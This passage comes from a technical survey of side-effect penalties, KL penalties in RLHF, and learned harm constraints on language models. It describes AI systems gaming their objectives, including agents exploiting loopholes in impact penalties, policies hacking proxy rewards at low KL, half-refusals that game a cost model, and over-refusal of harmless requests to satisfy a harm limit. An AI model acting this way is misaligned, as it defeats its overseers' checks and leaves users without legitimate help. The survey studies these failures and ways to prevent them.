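Another commenter thought the loophole arose because the penalty could not distinguish a second robot from a human bystander, and expected that complex worlds would need measures that included specific knowledge of those worlds. A third replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments. SafeLife supports that reply with respect to scale, but it doesn't address Armstrong's argument because its agents were not capable of anything like his plan.

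One proposed fix replaces the random auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward. An agent that cancelled this penalty would also lose the ability to do better at its task than by doing nothing. Critics objected that such a penalty no longer protects vases or anything else the task reward ignores. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, made a version of AUP one of five separate objectives, ranked so that deference to humans and low impact come before the task. One theorem covers agents that create further agents, and allows for some error in each learned objective. It addresses Armstrong's scenario directly, but with a mathematical guarantee rather than a test on a trained system.

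### The nearest unblocked strategy

The happiness example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay includes the same move. After its programmers forbid the AI to administer any psychoactive drug, it plans to build an external machine that will do so. When they forbid that too, it considers paying humans to do it, and then an advertising campaign. After each patch, the AI turns to the nearest option still open. For a while it goes back to helping people take out the rubbish, and every patch appears to have worked. Then it becomes more capable and finds options that nobody had considered. If Yudkowsky is right, good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence of how a more capable system will behave. He concludes that designers should list what an AI may do instead of what it may not.

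Side-effect penalties were meant to be harder to game because they cover side effects in general instead of a list of prohibited ones, but each version left a loophole. Penalising any departure from the starting state rewarded a policy for taking away someone's sushi before they could eat it. The inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the policy had done nothing, rewarded it for rescuing a vase and then breaking it. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, fixed both problems but missed delayed effects. Simulating what would happen after each action caught those effects, but the policy could still avoid the penalty by using a second robot.

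But people found most of these loopholes by thinking about the formulas, and then built small worlds to demonstrate them. The trained agents that offset or interfered were simple ones in worlds made for the purpose, and the repaired penalty passed every test in those worlds. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, which applies only to domains too rich for anyone to check all the alternatives. SafeLife comes closer to such a domain, but when the penalty there was too strong, the agent stood still instead of finding a way round it. His argument therefore fits the way researchers found loopholes better than it fits the behaviour of any agent they trained. None of these experiments tested his prediction about more capable systems.

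The best reply to Yudkowsky comes from the commenter Paul, who accepts nearly all of his argument. Paul argues that if nobody can write down what they want, a system that maximises something written down is the wrong design, and a penalty is just one more flawed formula inside it. The problem is then an objection to maximisers of explicit formulas, not to AI in general. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced systems will end up searching a rich space for a maximum anyway. He bet that even agents designed to take actions their overseers would approve of would do this, once someone worked out the details.

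Every version of the penalty was an explicit formula with a known flaw, which supports Paul's diagnosis. Researchers still use such penalties. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. In cases set up as traps, the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the improvement came from helping less.

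*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing but allows any scoring function in place of the attainable rewards. It also adjusts λ while the agent is running, so nobody has to guess the right value. Poor guesses made agents in both the gridworlds and SafeLife give up their tasks. The method comes with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this doesn't cover outcomes that nobody recognises as undesirable, and the rate can still be high for short periods.

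## Penalties for moving away from a trusted policy

A side-effect penalty compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. That comparison is not useful for a program that answers questions. Another kind of penalty compares the agent with a policy that people already trust, such as a human driver or a language model trained to imitate good answers. It penalizes any difference from that policy, without specifying which behaviours are bad. The designer assumes that the trusted policy rarely does anything terrible, so a policy that stays close to it rarely will either.

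### KL divergence

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

P(x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the trusted policy gives it. Suppose a trusted model praises a certain film half the time and pans it half the time, and after training it praises the film 90% of the time. Then

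$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

If the model always praised the film, KL would be log 2 (about 0.69), so dropping an answer altogether adds little to KL. But KL becomes infinite if the model starts giving an answer that the trusted policy never gives. Language models assign some probability to every string of text, so with them the penalty for a strange answer is large but finite.

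Most readers will have used a model trained with this penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score and π<sub>ref</sub> is the trusted policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The weight β serves the same purpose as λ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range of answers for which the reward model's scores are valid. In practice, the training program estimates KL at each token (a word or piece of a word) by subtracting the trusted model's log-probability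 from the policy's, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the program has both models' probabilities, there is no faulty sensor to exploit. The only remaining loophole is for a policy to behave badly while staying close to the trusted policy as measured by KL.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

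$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If praise for the film earns 1, criticism earns 0 and β is 0.5, the odds of praise over criticism rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model praises the film 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits how much the reward can change the policy, but the limit is the same whether the reward is correct or mistaken.

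### The penalty compared with stopping early

In ordinary RLHF nobody knows the true reward at every step, because human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of KL, and α and b for constants fitted to the data, the curve was

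$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - b\log d).$$

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, with various weights, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, as stopping training sooner would. At a given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores, so the extra proxy reward apparently reflected no real improvement.

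The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

Later work supports the curve but complicates the conclusion about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best penalty weight, β, depended on the reward model. As β shrank, performance dropped sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one.

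*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a variant that periodically replaces the trusted policy with the current one. Each stage multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward and β is the penalty weight, so k stages should give the same policy as a single stage with the weaker weight β/k. The proxy reward roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher than in a single stage. The true reward therefore seems to depend on the path training takes as well as on the overall strength of the penalty.

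### Tiny divergence, huge error

Gao and colleagues remarked that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved how bad this can get in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

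They prove that if the trusted policy's proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the trusted policy is arbitrarily small. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the real value V has a light tail, the real value of such policies approaches a level no higher than the trusted policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

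A case with two outcomes shows why. Suppose that ordinary answers earn 0, and that one freak answer earns a proxy reward of t but has no real value. The trained policy gives the freak answer with probability 10/t, so its average proxy reward is 10 whatever t is. If q is the probability that the trusted policy gives the freak answer, then KL is approximately

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{q}.$$

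With a heavy tail, q might be 1/t³. With a light tail, it might be e<sup>−t</sup>.

| Reward of the freak answer | How often the policy gives it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the more extreme the error, the less often the policy has to produce it to keep the proxy reward at 10, so KL shrinks towards zero. Cancelling the gain in the second row would take a β of about 35,000, and with a more extreme answer even that would be too small. In the light-tailed case, extreme answers are so rare under the trusted policy that KL stays near 10, and for any β above 1 the penalty exceeds the gain in proxy reward.

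The heavy-tailed policy games the penalty because it exploits the errors that the penalty was meant to guard against, yet its measured distance from the trusted policy stays low. The distance stays low because KL is a mean over answers, and nearly all of the policy's answers are normal.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the best policy's real value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The factor exp((V + X)/β) in the optimal policy's formula splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so answers with high real value gain probability just as they would if V were the whole reward. For example, if V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, β = 0.5 raises the average of each from 0 to 2. The proxy then rises by 4, half of which is real value, at a KL of 4.

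To see which case applies in practice, the researchers used two open reward models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for text with unusually high reward. A policy that used the best result from this search 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so that text would be a very poor exploit.

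This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. With light tails and independent errors, the real value should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because answers that the reward model overrates tend to be worse than average. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

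The theorem also shows only that disastrous policies exist, not that training would find them. In the example, the trusted policy gives the million-point answer once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts, so a training run that starts from it would almost certainly never find that answer. Capping the reward removes the problem in any case, but it can also erase differences that matter. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

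*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) deliberately produced the effect by giving the proxy reward a heavy tail. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward first rose with the proxy and then declined. The two rewards tracked each other more closely under higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in probability more heavily than KL does.

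### A proxy that is right about familiar behaviour

The chi-squared divergence also heavily penalises such increases. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) arrived at it in *Correlated Proxies* from a new definition of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy excludes nearly every proxy anyone would use. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy R̃ be r-correlated with the true reward R, meaning that the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions the trusted policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

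In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The proxy fails when a car parks on the ramp to keep the highway clear, which human drivers rarely do.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the trusted policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. Then

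$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is how often a policy is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing which states and actions a policy visits can raise the average of that remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from an increase in the true reward.

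With r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6 ≈ 0.17. If the policy has to move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −1.17, which no longer rules out a loss. Maximising the bound means maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. A proxy with a higher r therefore needs a lighter penalty.

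Chi-squared (χ²) averages the ratio of the two frequencies, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the trusted one, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table above, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million, so it rises from the first to the second while KL falls. A χ² penalty would also fail if the tail were so heavy that the reward had no finite variance, but the definition of an r-correlated proxy excludes that case.

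### How small changes in action add up

The other change is to compare the states that the policies visit, and not just their action probabilities. Imagine a simplified patient with diabetes who receives 400 doses of insulin. Each dose is slightly too large or slightly too small, and moves the patient's glucose down or up by one unit. The trusted policy chooses each half the time, so after 400 doses the glucose has typically drifted by about 20 units in one direction or the other. A trained policy chooses the smaller dose 60% of the time because insulin costs money. The KL between the action probabilities is

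$$0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8 \approx 0.02$$

per dose, which looks negligible. But the average glucose rises by 400 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 80 units, four times the usual drift. A penalty on action probabilities charges the same 0.02 for a dose whether the patient's glucose is normal or dangerous. A penalty on occupancy charges more and more as the patient enters states that the trusted policy almost never produces.

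Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL divergence with any weight, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the trusted policy on the proxy reward minus the penalty, but lower on the true reward. In their construction, the trusted policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state forever, and the harmful policy doubles that chance.

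The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the policy doesn't influence which prompt it gets. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the model's actions affect its later inputs.

Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's, and use its output to estimate the occupancy ratio. The penalty therefore relies on a learned estimate, which can introduce errors that KL on actions does not have. For stability, they also cap the penalty at each step and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ², even though χ² is meant to capture extreme values. They checked the network's estimates in the glucose simulation and found them close to the correct values.

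### Five environments

The traffic simulation was one of five environments in the experiments. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. The glucose controller's proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In a small gridworld, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but a sprinkler makes them all look watered. The fifth is RLHF with a small language model, where a larger reward model provides the "true" reward.

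The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
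| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the trusted one in every environment. With the chi-squared penalty, it beat the trusted policy in all five. A KL penalty on actions also prevented the collapse, but it brought almost no improvement in the pandemic simulation and none in the glucose simulation, where small differences accumulate. The paper describes occupancy penalties as consistently better, which is true of the version that compares states and actions together. In the traffic environment, however, chi-squared on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the trusted policy and worse than the −1.29 for chi-squared on actions.

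For each penalty, the table shows the weight that gave the best true reward, but a designer choosing a weight would not be able to see the true reward. A poor choice can make the result much worse. With chi-squared on action probabilities, a weight of 0.0001 gave −1.29 in traffic and a weight of 0.00004 gave −50.84. At the lower weight, the proxy reward for parking on the ramp outweighed the penalty. The theory gives a formula for the weight, but it requires r, which nobody can calculate exactly without the true reward.

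The RLHF runs show that KL can be unreliable from one run to the next. A separate language model compared the trained policies' answers with the trusted policy's. Across five runs, the policies with a chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. Those with a KL penalty won up to 54%, but one run won only 12%. That run clearly hacked its reward, but the win rate doesn't show whether it incurred a large KL penalty or found bad answers that KL barely penalized.

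### What closeness costs

These penalties discourage good departures from the trusted policy as well as bad ones. In traffic and glucose control, training with the chi-squared penalty still achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because good policies there differ greatly from the human strategies that the trusted policy imitated.

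Sometimes no penalty weight λ works. Suppose the trusted policy has a proxy reward of 3, a much better policy has 8 at a distance of 5 from the trusted policy, and a hacking policy has 12 at a distance of 4. The better policy scores higher than the trusted one only if λ is below 1, but it scores lower than the hacking policy at any λ, because the hacking policy is closer to the trusted policy and has a higher proxy reward.

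Studies of language and image models report smaller drawbacks of the same kind. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) argues that the penalty discourages a model from exploring at the few tokens where exploration matters most. Weakening the penalty where the old model had low confidence gave slightly better results than the standard penalty, though with wide margins of error. In *iADD* (2026), a study of image generators, a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the penalised version did not perform as well as the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty.

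Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this trade-off by dropping the trusted policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, their agent simulates some further training with and without it. The agent then scores both resulting policies using its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. This is closer to screening than to a penalty. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method still needs a trusted set of experiences that contain no hacking to start from. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected these in versions with the loophole removed, which requires knowing where the loophole is.

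### What the trusted policy has to be like

The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* is relative to the trusted policy, so a policy that stays close to a mediocre driver may remain mediocre. It also depends on the proxy having been designed for the kind of behaviour the trusted policy shows. In a talk about the paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the trusted policy as the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or that produced the data from which the reward was learned. In the tomato gridworld, the researchers built the trusted policy by training on the true reward and adding random actions. This is fine for a test, but a designer who could train on the true reward would not need a proxy.

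Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation and train the policy against that. This gives a tighter bound:

$$G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with r = 0.6, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.17 to 0.19. At χ² = 4, the worst possible loss shrinks from 1.17 to 0.89. In five environments, the policies trained for the worst case had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected. They also had higher average returns and varied less over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. But neither bound covers states that the trusted policy never visits. The correlation gives no information about those states, and the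 true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

The trusted policy is often an approximation. A designer may trust a group of careful people, but training can only compare the agent with a model that imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this weakens the penalty. When the data leave it unclear what the people would do in an unusual situation, the imitator gives some probability to acts they would never choose, so the KL penalty for those acts is only modest. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an act substantial probability only when there is strong evidence that the people might do it, and otherwise hands the decision to them. A KL penalty based on this imitator restrains the agent at least as strongly as one based on the people themselves would. However, there may be no policy that stays close to such a cautious imitator, and the people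 may have to keep helping it indefinitely.

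## Learned harm scores as constraints on language models

Keeping a language model close to a trusted policy cannot make it much safer than that policy. If the trusted policy often gives harmful answers, training has to move the model away from it, toward less harmful answers, which requires a measure of harm. Unlike torque, harm has no known formula, so researchers train a second model to predict which answers people would call harmful and use its score as the measure.

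### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people say which of two answers is better overall. This is hard to judge when the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, because a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected the two judgements separately in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

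A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the harm rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels. A positive cost marks an answer as harmful and a negative cost marks it as safe, with

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}.$$

A cost of 3 therefore means a 95% predicted chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

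$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

The averages are over prompts x and the policy's answers y. An adaptive multiplier enforces the limit, as in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, and training also includes the usual KL penalty.

The researchers applied the method in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. In each round, crowdworkers labelled the current model's answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those labels, then trained the policy against them. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that worked.

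On a set of test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would find its answer more helpful than Alpaca-7B's in about 89% of comparisons and less harmful in about 80%.

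Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 5 or more increased harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

The constraint mostly held, as judged by humans. The experiment used a model that is weak by today's standards and covered only single questions, not conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the approach to models that take images as well as text.

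### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score, so a policy can meet the limit while giving some harmful answers. For example, a model's answers to four prompts might get the harm scores below.

| Prompt | Cost | Cost above zero |
|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | −9 | 0 |
| A request for a racist joke, which the model refuses | −12 | 0 |
| A request for help with tax fraud | 4 | 4 |
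| A request for a stranger's home address | 5 | 5 |
| Average | −3 | 2.25 |

The average harm score is −3, so the model meets even the stricter limit of the later rounds, although it has helped with tax fraud and given away an address. If it refused the joke more emphatically and lowered that score from −12 to −16, the score for the tax fraud answer could rise by 4 and the average would still meet the limit.

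Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". To test whether it happens in training, they chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, even though the cost model scored nearly half of its answers as unsafe. Safe RLHF therefore provided little training signal to make the answers safer. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

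Their fix, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), shown in the last column. A very safe answer now earns no credit, so it can't offset a harmful one. In each batch, RePO trains the policy only for helpfulness on answers with a cost of zero or less, and for helpfulness minus a penalty on the rest. Jiang and colleagues' rule for simulated agents, which penalised only the runs that went over budget, works in much the same way.

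Peng and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a limit on every answer, provided λ can grow without bound. In practice they capped λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. A language model assigns some probability to every string of text, so no policy can rule out harmful answers completely. Since λ never decreases under their rule, a long enough run would raise it to the cap, after which it would act as a fixed weight.

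The table shows their results for policies that started from Alpaca-7B. SACPO is an earlier method that learns directly from people's preferences and doesn't score new answers with the cost model during training. The last column combines results on four other sets of prompts, weighted by size.

| Policy | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o, 100 prompts from the same test set | Safe according to GPT-4o, other prompts |
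|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 48% | 18% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 81% | 44% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 69% | 57% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 94% | 67% |

RePO was the safest on every measure. It also scored 1.01 higher than Alpaca-7B on the reward model's helpfulness scale, while Safe RLHF scored 0.71 lower. Results were similar on a second model, Llama3.2-3B, where the cost model classified 91.5% of RePO's answers as safe, compared with 76.7% of Safe RLHF's.

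The comparison on Alpaca-7B is a little unfair to Safe RLHF, because Peng and colleagues used the published model from its first round. That round used a limit of 0 and no prompts from the researchers' attacks. A model from a later round might have narrowed the gap.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but criticises it for offering no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even its limit on the average harm score.

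### Where the cost model is wrong

A limit on every answer still depends on the cost model to recognise harm. When Dai and colleagues tested their three cost models on labelled answers, the first correctly classified 95.6% as safe or harmful, but the second was right on only 84.5% and the third on 85.9%. The harder prompts added after the first round may explain the drop. The labels are also uncertain, because the crowdworkers often disagreed about safety.

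An error in the cost model matters most if training steers the policy towards it. One answer from the first-round model looks like an example. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model said it could not answer, discussed which weapons would be suitable, and then refused again. If the cost model assigns a lower cost to answers that contain refusals, whatever else they say, the policy had found a way to game it. But Dai and colleagues don't report the cost of this answer. They describe such half-refusals as an intermediate state on the way to a model both helpful and harmless. The final model refused the same question without discussing any weapons.

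Retraining the cost model each round in Safe RLHF probably helped, as with Anwar and colleagues' learned constraint, because the training data then included the policy's latest answers. But the cost model stays frozen within a round, so a policy can exploit the cost model's errors until the round ends.

Neither Dai and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues reports a case in which the harm score fell while people still found the answers harmful. In Safe RLHF, the harm score and the share of answers that people judged harmful fell together. Peng and colleagues used no human judges and measured harm with the same model they had used to train the policies, so their only independent check is GPT-4o.

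That check gave mixed results. GPT-4o rated slightly more of the original Alpaca-7B's responses as safe than the cost model did (48% against 44%), and fewer of the responses from the model trained with Safe RLHF (81% against 91%). A policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would produce this pattern. But the gap between the two ratings is even larger for SACPO, at 12 points, although SACPO did not train on the cost model's scores. With only 100 prompts, a difference of up to about 8 points could also be due to chance.

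On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO reduced the average cost from 7.51 to 4.12 and raised the share of answers that the cost model counted as safe from 42% to 54%. On a sample from the same test set, however, the share that GPT-4o judged safe fell from 37% to 35%. This disagreement may be evidence of errors in the cost model, but it is hardly evidence of gaming, because the policy never trained against that model.

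The figures for other prompts are low because those prompts are harder. GPT-4o already judged far fewer of Alpaca-7B's answers to them safe. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on these prompts, because it might be inaccurate on prompts so different from its training data. The worst results were on prompts that invite physically dangerous advice, such as holding soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Safe RLHF raised the share of safe answers to these from 16% to only 22%, and RePO raised it to 49%. A constraint learned from one set of prompts seems to carry over only partly to another.

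One way to avoid a cost model's errors is to train without one. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two algorithms that use human preferences directly, with no fitted reward model, and proves that they converge to the best policy within the limit. People then have to keep supplying judgements throughout training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such methods find out how to improve a policy by running slightly altered versions of it and asking people about the results, and that the altered versions may themselves be harmful. The paper's algorithm keeps every policy that it runs during training within the limits, with high probability, which is what Ray and colleagues wanted for robots.

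### Refusing too much

A policy can lower its harm score most easily by refusing. The designer wants it to refuse harmful requests, but when it refuses a harmless one, it satisfies the constraint without doing the task. Dai and colleagues knew about this problem and relied on the reward model to discourage refusal.

A limit on the average cost can make over-refusal worse. If the cost model scores a refusal lower than an ordinary helpful answer, then refusing to explain how to bake bread lowers the average and leaves more room under the limit for the answer about tax fraud. RePO counts both the refusal and the helpful bread answer as zero, so refusing has no such effect. This may be one reason RePO's helpfulness score rose while Safe RLHF's fell.

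But RePO doesn't remove the problem completely. If the cost model mistakes a good answer about, say, kitchen knives for a harmful one, the penalty still pushes the policy towards refusing. Neither paper reports how often its models refused harmless requests. Their test prompts were mostly about safety, where an unnecessary refusal is hard to notice.

### Rewards that stop at a target

A limit can also apply to the reward itself. Gao and colleagues had shown that increasing a reward model's score improves answers only up to a point, after which it makes them worse. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this the proxy point and train the policy to reach it but not exceed it.

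They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to supply the next line in everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They evaluated the text by averaging several other measures of its quality and variety, in place of human judges. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this evaluation score rose at first and then fell.

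The best targets for the two rewards together differed from the two separate turning points. The rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. A designer who tunes each reward separately will therefore set the wrong targets.

With a target θ<sub>i</sub> for each reward r<sub>i</sub>, one version of the method solves

$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

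where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model. This reverses the usual roles, because the policy now tries to change as little as possible and the rewards are the constraints. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can be positive or negative. While a reward is below its target, training pushes it up. If it overshoots, its multiplier can turn negative, and training then penalises the same quantity it used to reward. Another version only requires each reward to reach at least its target. The multiplier then drops to zero once the policy gets there, but the reward may drift past the target as training raises the others.

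With a single reward and a positive multiplier μ, this method is equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty. Maximising μr − KL gives the same policy as maximising r − βKL with β = 1/μ, so the target just sets the penalty weight. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with one learned reward model as a baseline. The original version is more useful with several rewards, because it finds a separate weight for each.

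Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved the evaluation score. The constraints stop training before flaws in the rewards do much damage, but they don't repair those flaws. Someone has to find the stopping point, and the researchers did so either by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs or by adjusting the targets during a single run. Both methods require repeated access to the evaluation score. If the evaluation were human judgement, people would have to rate answers throughout.

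### Capping the part of the reward that pays for hacking

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start from a model already trained with RLHF and infer what its training rewarded. They then try to separate the useful part of that reward from the part that encourages hacking, and limit only the second.

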